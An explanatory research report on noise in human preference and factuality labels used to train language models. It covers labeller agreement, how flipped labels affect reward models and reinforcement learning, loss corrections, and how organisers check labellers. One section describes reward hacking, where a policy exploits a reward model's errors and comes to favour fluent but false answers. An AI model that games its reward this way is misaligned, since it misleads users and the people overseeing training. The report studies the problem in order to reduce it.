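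Shared errors and uneven difficulty also make the estimate of accuracy too high. Suppose all labellers believe the same myth on a tenth of the items and make independent errors on the rest. If they agree 73% of the time, their accuracy is about 73%, but the formula would put it at 84%. Now suppose instead that labellers always get half the items right and guess on the other half. They are right 75% of the time and also agree 75% of the time, but the formula would put their accuracy at 85%.

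A flip rate means little when there is no right answer. The 73% for WebGPT describes choices about overall usefulness, so some of the disagreement may reflect different tastes. People can even disagree about whether a question is factual. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), two people judged why experts had rejected 178 comments from reviews of scientific papers. They disagreed on 38, and for 17 of these one person saw a factual error where the other saw a matter of judgment.

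The formula fits the figures from the summarisation project poorly. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labellers 77%. By the formula, researchers would be right 84% of the time and labellers 90%, so two labellers should agree about 82% of the time. In the training data, they agreed 72% of the time. These rates come from different sets of comparisons, and some have margins of error of up to four points. The 16% flip rate for WebGPT is therefore a rough estimate, useful mainly for judging how large the problem might be.

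### Rates for choices between answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which labellers chose the best of four texts. The table compares its agreement rates with those of later projects. All the rates are for judgements of overall quality or a particular style, in which accuracy was at most one consideration.

| Task | Options | People compared | Agreement rate |
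|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT answers | A, B or tie | Two labellers | 73% |
| WebGPT answers | A, B or tie | Labeller and researcher | 74% |
| InstructGPT answers | Ranking | Two labellers who passed screening | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT answers | Ranking | Two labellers without screening | 77.3% |
| Summaries, 2020 | A or B, ties excluded | Two researchers | 73% |
| Summaries, 2020 | A or B, ties excluded | Labeller and researcher | 77% |
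| Summaries, 2019 | Best of four | Labeller and researcher | 46% |
| Texts with a given sentiment, 2019 | Best of four | Labeller and researcher | 38% |
| Both 2019 tasks | Best of four | Two researchers | About 60% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares the low rates from 2019 with the 77% from 2020, when researchers trained the labellers more thoroughly and kept in closer touch with them. Part of the difference comes from the number of options, because guessing gives 25% agreement on a four-way choice and 50% on a two-way choice. Correcting for this in the same way as κ gives 0.17 and 0.28 for 2019 and 0.54 for 2020. That is still a clear improvement, though leaving out ties probably helped.

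For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose the labellers for their training data, but these labellers agreed with each other less often than a separate group who had not taken the test.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected noise rates from earlier work and put the usual range at 20% to 40%. For human labellers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the range was 19% to 37%. Noise here means disagreement with a reference, such as an expert's choice, and experts make mistakes too. If the expert is no more accurate than the labeller, the MT-Bench range implies that the labeller is wrong roughly 11% to 25% of the time. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that human labellers agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time.

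Gao and colleagues also list a rate of 34.8% for WebGPT's data, but this is how often a reward model disagreed with the labels, so it combines the model's errors with the labellers'. If 16% of the labels are wrong, even a model that always identified the better answer would disagree with 16% of them.

The same problem affects the newest estimates for public preference datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. The share of labels it flagged varied widely.

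| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The last figure probably means that the model could not predict many of the preferences, sound or not, rather than that SHP's labels are barely better than chance, as a literal reading would suggest. A model can also learn an error that most labellers make, and then it will not flag that error. A second person's judgement is better evidence, although people can share errors too.

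### Audits of factuality labels

Labellers agree much more often when they judge short factual answers. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), two people labelled samples of answers from three sets of questions and agreed on 88% to 96% of them, with κ between 0.76 and 0.91. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), which covers Hindi texts by people and by AI, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.776 for factuality. Labellers agreed less on whether a person or an AI had written the text, where Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, was 0.54.

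Claims from longer answers are harder to label. The two people in Amatya and colleagues' audit saw the same search results for each claim, and could call it supported only if the evidence covered every part of it, including names, dates and numbers. They still agreed on only 77.8% of claims, with a κ of 0.50. By the formula, this implies a flip rate of about 13%. The sample was chosen to include roughly equal numbers of claims that an automatic checker had called supported and unsupported, so the rate may differ for an ordinary mix. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that, on pairs of long factual answers, human labellers matched the reference labels less often than AI labellers with a fact-checking tool.

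Errors also remain in the datasets that researchers use to test fact-checkers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined 1,749 items from 14 of these datasets. Each item has a label for whether a document supports a statement. Four AI models judged every item, and people then inspected the 344 where a model had disagreed with the original label and given convincing reasons. They found that 117 of the 1,749 items (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous.

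The most common source of ambiguity, at 38%, was incomplete or indirect information in the document. Wording with several possible meanings accounted for 30%, missing background knowledge for 20%, and rounding for 10%. In one example, the label depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" and "United" meant the same football club. In another, the document gave a figure of 1000.3 and the statement gave 1000.

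These rates are probably too low. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 items, where the models and the original labellers may have made the same mistakes. Seo and colleagues had also first discarded about 42% of the available items because an AI model judged the statements too unclear to verify. Two people judged each inspected item, and at first they agreed on only 52.4%, though these items had been chosen as the most doubtful.

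Huang and colleagues found a similar level of doubtful labels when they tested their own automatic fact-checker on two existing datasets. It matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers. After they reviewed the disagreements and stopped counting those they attributed to faulty or ambiguous labels, its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% and 93.0%. About a tenth of the labels were therefore open to dispute, at least in the judgment of the checker's own developers.

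In their main study, the researchers recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student checked claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own field. The researchers knew the correct answers for 143 of the claims, including 120 they had made wrong, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The students labelled only 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Of the 56 they got wrong, at most 23 were unaltered claims, so they missed at least 33 of the planted errors.

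This result does not give an error rate for ordinary labelling, because the researchers built most of the test claims to contain plausible mistakes. The sample was also small, since 15 reports at three per expert implies about five experts. But if labellers are this inaccurate, agreement between them is close to meaningless. With two possible labels and independent errors, two people who are each right 60.8% of the time would agree on 52% of claims, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

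Huang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to how narrow expertise is. In an earlier trial, even switching topics within language-model research made checking slower and less accurate. Senior researchers were often less familiar with the fine details than PhD students. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, since the experts had to pass the hidden checks to receive full pay and reported high confidence in their labels.

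## What label noise does to training

Random label errors do little harm to training if every item is equally likely to be mislabelled. They do much more harm if they occur mainly on questions of fact, because training then rewards whatever labellers can judge more easily.

### When every label is equally likely to be wrong

Suppose that labellers who made no mistakes would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that each label then flips with probability ε. A label can favour A because it started that way and stayed, or because it started as B and flipped. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, describe noise this way:

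observed preference for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

A rough estimate of WebGPT's flip rate is 16%. At that rate, a true preference of 90% appears as 77%, and one of 60% appears as 57%. Both move towards 50%, but they would cross it only if the flip rate exceeded 50%. Labellers therefore still choose the better answer more often than the worse one, and a reward model with enough data will still rank the two correctly.

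Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. The random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a preference half as strong takes four times as many labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate | How a true preference of 90% appears | Labels needed, compared with noise-free labels |
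|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 1.2 times |
| 16% | 77% | 2.2 times |
| 35% | 62% | 11 times |
| 45% | 54% | 100 times |

These multiples suit close comparisons. They are too low for obvious ones, which a single noise-free label would settle.

By this estimate, WebGPT's 16,000 training comparisons contained about as much information as 7,400 noise-free ones. But doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8%, so removing all the noise might have raised it by about 2%. If noise always had the same effect as having fewer labels, a developer could choose the cheaper of better labeling procedures and more labels.

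Uniform noise also shrinks the differences between rewards. If flawless labellers would choose answer A over answer B 95% of the time, the reward model should score A 2.9 points above B. With 16% of labels flipped, only 81% of labels favour A, and the gap falls to 1.4 points. Even if flawless labellers would always choose A, this noise would limit the gap to ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7. In reinforcement learning, a better answer then raises the policy's reward by less, while the KL penalty for changing the policy stays the same, so the policy changes less. Developers can offset much of this by weakening the penalty.

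### When accuracy is harder to judge than fluency

Real labellers make more mistakes on some items than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate of flipped labels vary with the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart a model scores them. It includes length because long answers take more effort to read. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. If a user wants something rescheduled to 10 a.m. and one reply says 2 p.m., nearly everyone will prefer the other reply. But labellers may well split between a reply that offers practical help and one that offers sympathy.

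For factuality labels, the most worrying difference is between facts and style, because clumsy writing is easier to spot than a wrong date. An example with invented numbers shows what this does to the reward:

1. **Accuracy.** When two answers differ only in accuracy, labellers choose the accurate one 65% of the time. The reward model therefore learns that accuracy is worth ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points.
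2. **Fluency.** When two answers differ only in fluency, labellers choose the fluent one 90% of the time. Fluency is therefore worth ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20 points.
3. **A conflict.** A fluent false answer now competes with a clumsy true one. If the two rewards simply add up, the false answer leads by 2.20 − 0.62 = 1.58 points. By the preference formula, it wins about 83% of the time.

The reward can favour fluency even if none of these labellers prefers it to truth. Suppose that with unlimited time and knowledge they would choose the accurate answer 95% of the time. Accuracy would then be worth 2.94 points, and the clumsy true answer would win 68% of the time. Flipping a third of the labels on factual comparisons would lower the 95% to 65%, which is enough to make the fluent false answer win more often. Uniform noise would leave accuracy worth more than fluency. For example, if 16% of both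 kinds of label were flipped, accuracy would be worth 1.42 points and fluency 1.22.

More labels of the same kind only make the estimates of 0.62 for accuracy and 2.20 for fluency more precise. When two answers differ only in accuracy, taking the majority of five labels raises the accurate answer's win rate from 65% to 76%. But if a single labeller prefers the fluent false answer 83% of the time, a majority of five will prefer it 96% of the time. In this example, accuracy outweighs fluency only if labellers recognise the accurate answer more than 90% of the time.

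Real labellers may not simply add up an answer's qualities. WebGPT's instructions gave unsupported claims top priority, and a labeller who found a serious error might reject the answer however well it read. But this rule helps only with errors that labellers find. The 65% figure is also plausible for difficult material, since the PhD students in the DeepFact study labelled only 61% of its test claims correctly.

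### Experiments that add noise on purpose

Researchers can measure the damage from label noise only if they know which labels are wrong, so Gao and colleagues generated the labels themselves. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on real human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply helpfully in a conversation.

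For each prompt, the small model wrote eight answers, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A simulated labeller chose the better answer in each pair, with a flip rate set from 5% to 50%. The researchers trained the small model on these choices with DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. The large reward model then compared the small model's answers from before and after this training. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which it preferred the trained model's answer.

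The simulated labellers made three kinds of error:

- **Random noise** flips every choice with the same probability.
- **Stochastic noise** makes errors more likely when the two answers have similar scores.
- **Gaussian noise** adds a random amount to each answer's score before comparing them, much as an imprecise reward model would.

Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45%, where the win rate was above 50%. At 50%, the labels were random and training made the model slightly worse. The type of noise made no significant difference.

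The arithmetic for uniform flips explains the shape of this curve. A developer needs about 6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 30% as without noise, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. A large dataset can compensate for a 30% flip rate far more easily than for a 45% one. Xu and colleagues quote the finding as a 30% loss for a 10% increase in flips, but don't mention that it applies only when the labels are already close to useless. At the flip rates usually reported for human labels, the curve is much less steep.

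Gao and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to other training methods and models but did not test this. They also measured quality by a single overall score. Their simulated labellers could be imprecise about that score, but they were never worse at judging accuracy than at judging fluency. The finding that all three kinds of noise do similar harm therefore does not apply to the example above.

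### Why some models learn from mostly wrong labels

Some models improve even when most of the labels are wrong. The evidence comes mainly from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where a program compares the model's answer to a question, such as a maths problem, with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Here the labels are the entries in the key, and label noise means that some of them are wrong.

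Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced part of the answer key with the wrong answers the model gave most often. With up to 30% of the entries wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a correct key. Qwen models kept improving in maths and science even with 70% wrong. Llama models did noticeably worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

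In maths, Llama earned almost the same reward during training however many entries in the answer key were wrong, which suggests that it memorised the key. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between models to what each had learned beforehand. They trained a small Llama model on another 52 billion tokens (pieces of words) of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. After that, it too could learn with 70% of the key wrong.

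Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge the most striking claims that training is robust to label noise. Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained on a completely wrong answer key came within 5% of one trained on a correct key. Zhu and Kang checked the wrong key with GPT-5 Pro and other tools, and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the program had failed to recognise the correct answer in another form.

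After these entries were removed, the retrained model scored 8.5% to 10% lower than with a correct answer key, depending on the test. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When only 10% of the entries were wrong, the score was 1.5% lower.

Zhu and Kang also studied errors people had actually made, in a dataset of questions paired with database queries. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples (62%) and corrected them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. This result is probably the best guide to the harm from human mistakes, although a faulty query differs from a wrong judgment about a fact, and the error rate was unusually high.

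The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A loss of a few percent at 10% to 30% noise can be described as robustness or damage, depending on what one expected. The remaining disagreement is mostly about very high noise, where it matters whether errors cancel out.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out when they do. Their theory depends on a single number:

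J = (share of right answers that earn the reward) − (share of wrong answers that earn it)

If J is positive, right answers earn more on average, and training gradually makes them more common. Noise slows this change but does not alter the end result. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues added noise to the rewards of a model learning to program and found that learning reversed where J changed sign. When right and wrong answers are equally likely to get a flipped label, J equals 1 − 2ε, the same factor as before.

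J can be low even when most labels are correct, because labellers may miss the few false claims. If they approve every claim, J is zero, and the model learns nothing about accuracy from the labels because true and false claims earn the same reward.

Independent flips cancel out over many attempts at the same question, because right answers still earn the reward more often than wrong ones. Lv and colleagues reported that a model learned well with 40% of its rewards flipped this way. A wrong entry in an answer key does not cancel out, because every right answer to that question fails and every answer that matches the wrong entry passes, which makes J negative for that question. Zhu and Kang similarly object to Lv and colleagues' result because the programs that check answers normally return the same verdict for the same answer every time.

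The model can still improve if what it learns from the correctly labelled questions carries over to the rest. This probably happens more easily when the model can already use sound methods, which would explain why Qwen improved despite so many wrong labels in maths but not in graph problems. Less may carry over between isolated facts, since learning when the Treaty of Versailles was signed does not help much with a question about a drug's dosage.

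### How optimisation amplifies errors in the reward

A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. Even if the errors in its training labels were independent, its own errors are fixed once it has been trained. Generating more answers does not average these errors out, and choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to favor those that the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Without the error, the best of 64 answers would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one. With the error, the highest-scoring answer is only about 1.7 standard deviations better, and the error adds another 1.7 to its score, so half of its apparent advantage is error.

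Quality still rises in this simple case, only more slowly. Overoptimisation usually requires errors that favour something at the expense of quality, such as length, confidence or polish. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that this happens when noisy human labels combine with neural networks' tendency to learn superficial cues that predict those labels. When the evidence about substance is weak, length and phrasing are easier to learn.

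The standard loss makes this worse by giving the most weight to labels that contradict the reward model's scores. Suppose the model already scores the better answer 3 points higher. A flipped label then narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for a correct label that widens it, so one wrong label counts about as much as 20 right ones. Wang and colleagues point out that mislabelled pairs often contradict the model's scores in this way, and that the model may then overfit to them.

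Pan and colleagues, who used Cleanlab to look for doubtful labels, argue that reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's mistakes because the policy learns to produce outputs that the model scores too highly. Raising the KL penalty is the obvious defence, but it does not correct the labels that the policy learns from. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with DPO, a higher penalty generally did not reduce the harm from noise and sometimes increased it.

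### Noise in evaluation and tuning

Developers also use human labels to choose between versions of a system. Nakano and colleagues kept about 5,500 of WebGPT's comparisons for evaluation, including adjusting the training settings. They also used human judgments to choose how much randomness the finished system should have when generating text.

Suppose one setting is slightly better than another, so that flawless labellers would prefer its answers 55% of the time. Detecting that preference at two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons. With 16% of labels flipped, the measured preference falls to 53.4%, and the test takes about 870 comparisons. At ten minutes each, that is 144 hours of work instead of 67. The 5,500 comparisons would be enough for about 13 such tests without noise, but six with it.

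Random label noise also makes real improvements look smaller. If 16% of labels were flipped at random, WebGPT's 56% win rate against its human demonstrators would correspond to a true win rate of (0.56 − 0.16)/0.68, or 59%. Random flips don't change the winner on average, and a developer who knows the flip rate can correct the figure.

Uneven noise is more dangerous because the evaluation can reward the same error that training introduced. In the example above, labellers chose the fluent false answer over the clumsy true one 83% of the time. If similar labellers evaluate the finished model, a policy that has moved from clumsy true answers to fluent false ones will seem much better. Only a test that measures accuracy in some other way would reveal the problem.

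### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If developers know the flip rate, they can change the loss so that wrong labels cancel out on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains the version for DPO, called *Robust DPO*. The guide (2026) gives the corrected loss as:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose that A is the better answer, the model scores it 1 point higher, and ε is 0.16. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label says A and 1.31 if it says B. The correction works as follows:

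1. If the label says A, the corrected loss is (0.84 × 0.31 − 0.16 × 1.31)/0.68, or 0.08.
2. If the label says B, it is (0.84 × 1.31 − 0.16 × 0.31)/0.68, or 1.55.
3. The label says A 84% of the time and B 16% of the time, so the average is 0.84 × 0.08 + 0.16 × 1.55, or 0.31. This is what the model would have got from a correct label.

The correction removes the bias but does not restore the lost information. Individual losses vary more after the correction, and the variation grows as ε approaches 50%, where the formula divides by zero. The developer also has to know ε, and estimates based on agreement between labellers are rough.

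Wang and colleagues propose a loss that tolerates an overestimate of the flip rate. It includes the chance of a flip in the predicted probability, so a label that strongly contradicts the model exerts less force. With ε set to 0.16, the force of 0.95 in the earlier example falls to 0.16. They report better results than earlier methods, but their guarantee assumes that one answer in each pair is definitely better. This assumption fits a choice between a right and a wrong date better than a choice between two partly correct explanations.

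Neither formula accounts for flip rates that differ between items. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction for reinforcement learning with half of the answer key wrong. It brought no consistent improvement, even though they supplied the true noise rate. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that many older methods estimate how often one label in a fixed list turns into another, which transfers badly to this setting because a wrong answer to an open question can be almost anything.

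### Keeping only the clearest comparisons

Developers can also discard doubtful labels. Gao and colleagues used a reward model to estimate how likely people would be to prefer one answer to the other, and kept only the pairs where the model's confidence exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs but consistently improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, where errors are concentrated in close comparisons. It didn't help with random flips, which are as common in clear comparisons as in close ones. Very high thresholds, such as 0.99, worsened results because they left too little data.

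This test was unusually favourable, because the filter used the same large reward model that defined the right answers. A real project has no such model and would have to filter with one trained on its own noisy labels, which could do more harm than good for factual accuracy. In the earlier example, a pair that differs only in accuracy would have a confidence of 0.65, and a pair that differs only in fluency would have 0.90. A threshold of 0.8 would discard the accuracy pairs and keep the fluency pairs.

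Finding the individual labels that are wrong is also difficult. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate that, with one label per comparison, even someone who knew the true rewards would have a 1/(1 + e^d) chance of misjudging whether a label had been flipped, where d is the gap between the two answers' rewards. For a gap of 1 point, that chance is 27%. Finding every flipped label among 16,000 would require gaps of about 10 points, and labellers would almost never disagree about answers that far apart except by accident.

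Their method therefore gives each label a weight instead of trying to sort all the labels into right and wrong. When the model strongly contradicts a label, the method reduces the label's weight or reverses the label. In a test with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, the resulting model did not get worse as the noise increased, and it did better than ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. However, the method starts from an ordinary DPO model and relies on that model being broadly right. If that model already favors fluency over accuracy, the method may down-weight or reverse labels that were right.

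### Using a small set of trusted labels

CleanRM, published in October 2026, addresses uneven noise directly. It needs a small number of trusted labels, which a developer might get by having experts check some items or by labelling them several times. The method applies to verdicts on single answers, good or bad, and not to comparisons. It has four steps:

1. **Estimate two error rates for every item.** A small network reads the question and answer and predicts μ, the chance that labellers call a good answer bad, and ν, the chance that they call a bad answer good.
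2. **Correct the labels.** With good counted as 1 and bad as 0, the corrected value is (label − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a "good" becomes 1.17 and a "bad" becomes −0.5. For an answer that really is good, labellers say so 90% of the time, and the average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.
3. **Compare with the trusted labels.** The network adjusts its estimates until answers with similar content have similar values in the corrected and the trusted sets. It measures the mismatch with *optimal transport*, the lowest total cost of turning one collection of points into another.
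4. **Train the reward model.** The loss is a version of the corrected loss above, with each item's own μ and ν in place of a single flip rate.

Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the original training labels as the trusted set and flipped some of the others, with a probability that varied from item to item. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the unaltered test labels that each reward model explained. A negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting the average label.

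| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one flip rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the strongest of the other methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single flip rate for all items helped on every dataset, but estimating a separate rate for each item helped considerably more. CleanRM also had the lowest average squared error, though several other methods had a lower average absolute error.

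CleanRM also had an advantage in reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two language models and measured how safely they responded to harmful requests in the HarmBench test. Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 after training with the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 with CleanRM. For LLaMA3.1-8B, the scores were 0.522 and 0.696.

These are good results for a method that needs so few trusted labels, but the noise was artificial, and the labels concerned helpfulness, overall quality and the severity of harm. The trusted labels were the original ones from each dataset, which also contain errors. Trusted labels for factual accuracy would also be harder to get, since someone has to find out what is true.

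The formulas also require μ + ν to be less than 1 for every item, which is the same as requiring a positive J. Labellers must therefore be more likely to approve a good answer than a bad one. If they cannot tell the two apart, their labels contain no information for the formulas to recover. If the experts who supply the trusted labels believe the same myth as everyone else, CleanRM will treat it as true.

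## What label noise does to the monitoring of labellers

No correction to the loss can recover information from labels that someone picked at random, so developers also need to find out which labellers work carefully. They mostly compare each labeller's judgments with another person's, but they learn little from this when careful people often disagree too.

### How organisers check labellers

Organisers have five common tools:

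- In a paid trial, newcomers complete some tasks and the organiser reads their work before taking them on.
- Gold items are tasks to which the organisers already know the answer. They mix these into the ordinary work.
- Peer agreement is how often a labeller gives the same labels as other people on tasks that they all do.
- In an expert audit, a specialist or a senior labeller goes over a sample of finished work.
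- Repeated items are tasks that the same labeller receives twice, so that the organiser can see whether the two labels match.

In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used a trial of a few hours, manual checks and a common set of about 100 comparisons. At ten minutes per comparison, the common set would take each labeller about 17 hours. They also paid by the hour, which removed one reason to rush, and surveyed labellers about which shortcuts they had found.

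For most of the project, labellers had to complete the full procedure on only a tenth of the tasks and could give just the final choice on the rest. When a labeller completes the full procedure, an organiser can see which claims the labeller thought unsupported, and so can trace a bad choice to a cause. From the final choice alone, the organiser can tell only whether the two of them agree.

### How noise hides a careless labeller

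The earlier link between agreement and accuracy extends to a careful labeller who is right with probability a and a reference that is right with probability g. The reference may be a researcher, another labeller or an answer key. For a two-way choice with independent errors:

agreement = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)

Someone who tosses a coin agrees with any reference half the time. The gap between the careful labeller and the coin-tosser is therefore:

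agreement − 1/2 = (2a − 1)(2g − 1)/2

If both the labeller and the reference are right 95% of the time, the gap is 0.9 × 0.9 / 2, or 40.5 points. If both are right 84% of the time, the rough estimate for WebGPT, the gap falls to 23.1 points.

A tired labeller who guesses on 30% of the tasks and does the rest properly is a more likely problem than one who guesses on everything. The tired labeller's agreement rate moves 30% of the way towards the rate expected from pure guessing. If labellers are 95% accurate when they work properly, that is a fall of 12 points, from 90.5% to 78.4%. If they are 84% accurate, the fall is only 7 points, from 73.1% to 66.2%.

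Suppose the organiser flags anyone whose agreement rate is below a cut-off, and wants to flag 80% of such guessers but only 5% of careful labellers. The number of shared tasks this takes is approximately:

n = [(1.645 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

Here p is the careful labeller's agreement rate, q is the guesser's, and the constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The results below are calculations, not measurements from any project.

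| Accuracy when careful | Accuracy of the reference | Careful labeller agrees | Guesser agrees | Tasks needed | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 78.4% | 47 | 8 |
| 84% | 100% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 91 | 15 |
| 84% | 95% | 80.6% | 71.4% | 126 | 21 |
| 84% | 84% | 73.1% | 66.2% | 265 | 44 |

Hilton's claim about monitoring therefore holds up well. When accuracy falls from 95% to 84%, training needs about three quarters more labels, but checking a labeller takes more than five times as much work. Noise enters the monitoring calculation twice, through the labeller and through the reference. Training can also pool everyone's labels, whereas monitoring needs separate evidence about each person.

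WebGPT's 100 shared tasks would have caught this guesser less than half of the time. A set of 265 would hardly have been practical, because the 51 contractors outside the top five completed an average of only about 210 comparisons each, if the comparisons were divided like the rest of the data.

Gross cheating is much easier to find. Even at 84% accuracy, about 25 tasks are enough to catch someone who guesses on everything, and those fit into a trial of a few hours. Noise mainly makes it harder to detect people who are careless some of the time.

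Agreement rates also can't distinguish carelessness from lack of skill. A labeller who tries hard on every task but is right only 74% of the time will agree with the reference exactly as often as the one who guesses on 30%. Their labels are equally noisy, so the difference doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to drop the noisiest labellers, but it does matter to one deciding whether a labeller needs training or supervision.

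Improving the reference is usually cheaper than lengthening the test, because every labeller can take the same test. In the table, a perfect reference cuts the number of tasks from 265 to 91. But hiring experts does not guarantee a good reference. If the reference were only as accurate as the PhD students in the DeepFact study (60.8%), the careful labeller would agree with it 57.3% of the time and the guesser 55.1%, and telling them apart would take about 3,100 tasks.

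The same experts did far better when they reviewed existing verdicts. In the University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, they compared the original reasoning for a verdict with new evidence from a challenger and chose the stronger case. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. A reference that accurate would reduce the 3,100 tasks to about 165. The test claims were unusually hard, so an ordinary project should not expect these two figures, but they show how much the reference matters.

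### Comparing labellers with themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model carelessness in much the same way. Their labeller judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses at random between the two answers. Careful labellers can still disagree, though. If 60% of people would prefer answer A, a careful labeller picks A with probability 60%. When there is a right answer, their formula for agreement with an expert reduces to the one above, with η = 0.7 for the labeller who guesses on 30% of tasks.

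Liu and colleagues first calculated a lower limit on the errors of any test based on expert checks, even one that used the exact share of people who prefer each answer, and applied it to four public datasets. On three of them, experts would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per labeller to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. On the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, they would need to check far fewer. A labeller might produce 1,000 labels a week, of which experts would have to redo several hundred. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling, and would then need a way to check the experts.

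They propose repeated items instead. The chance that a labeller's two labels for the same item match is:

self-agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here, a careful labeller changes the label a fraction δ/2 of the time. If careful people repeat 90% of their labels, δ is 0.2, and the labeller who guesses on 30% of tasks repeats only 78%. By the same calculation as before, about 50 repeated items would then be enough, with no expert involved. The main advantage of this method is that the result does not depend on how often careful people disagree with each other.

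But it does depend on δ, which Liu and colleagues expect to be small. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students matched their own earlier choices only 60% of the time, although the two rounds used different formats and allowed a third option. If careful people repeated 75% of their labels, the organiser would need about 220 repeated items, and most of the advantage over a noisy reference would disappear.

Repeated items also test consistency, not accuracy. A labeller who always picks the longer answer will give the same labels each time, and so will one who keeps believing the same myth. This matters less for preference labels, where a stable opinion may be all the organiser can ask for, than for factuality labels, which can be consistent and still wrong.

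### What gold items can test

Gold items give the organiser a near-perfect reference. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements for these items. The answer must be certain, because when careful people would split evenly, nobody can tell a considered choice from a random one. The item must also have the same form as the ordinary work, because labellers who recognise a test can take care over it and neglect the rest. The researchers suggest using a few tens to a hundred gold items, since labellers can exploit a small set.

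Gold items test labellers very efficiently when their correct answers are certain. Suppose a careful labeller gets 98% of the gold items right, and one who guesses on 30% of tasks gets about 84% right. If an organiser gave each labeller 18 gold items and flagged everyone who missed two or more, the test would catch about 82% of such guessers and wrongly flag 5% of careful labellers.

Liu and colleagues used a reward model to find suitable items, choosing the pairs it was most confident about. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, its predictions matched more than 90% of the existing labels for the most confident tenth of pairs. People can then remove any doubtful items.

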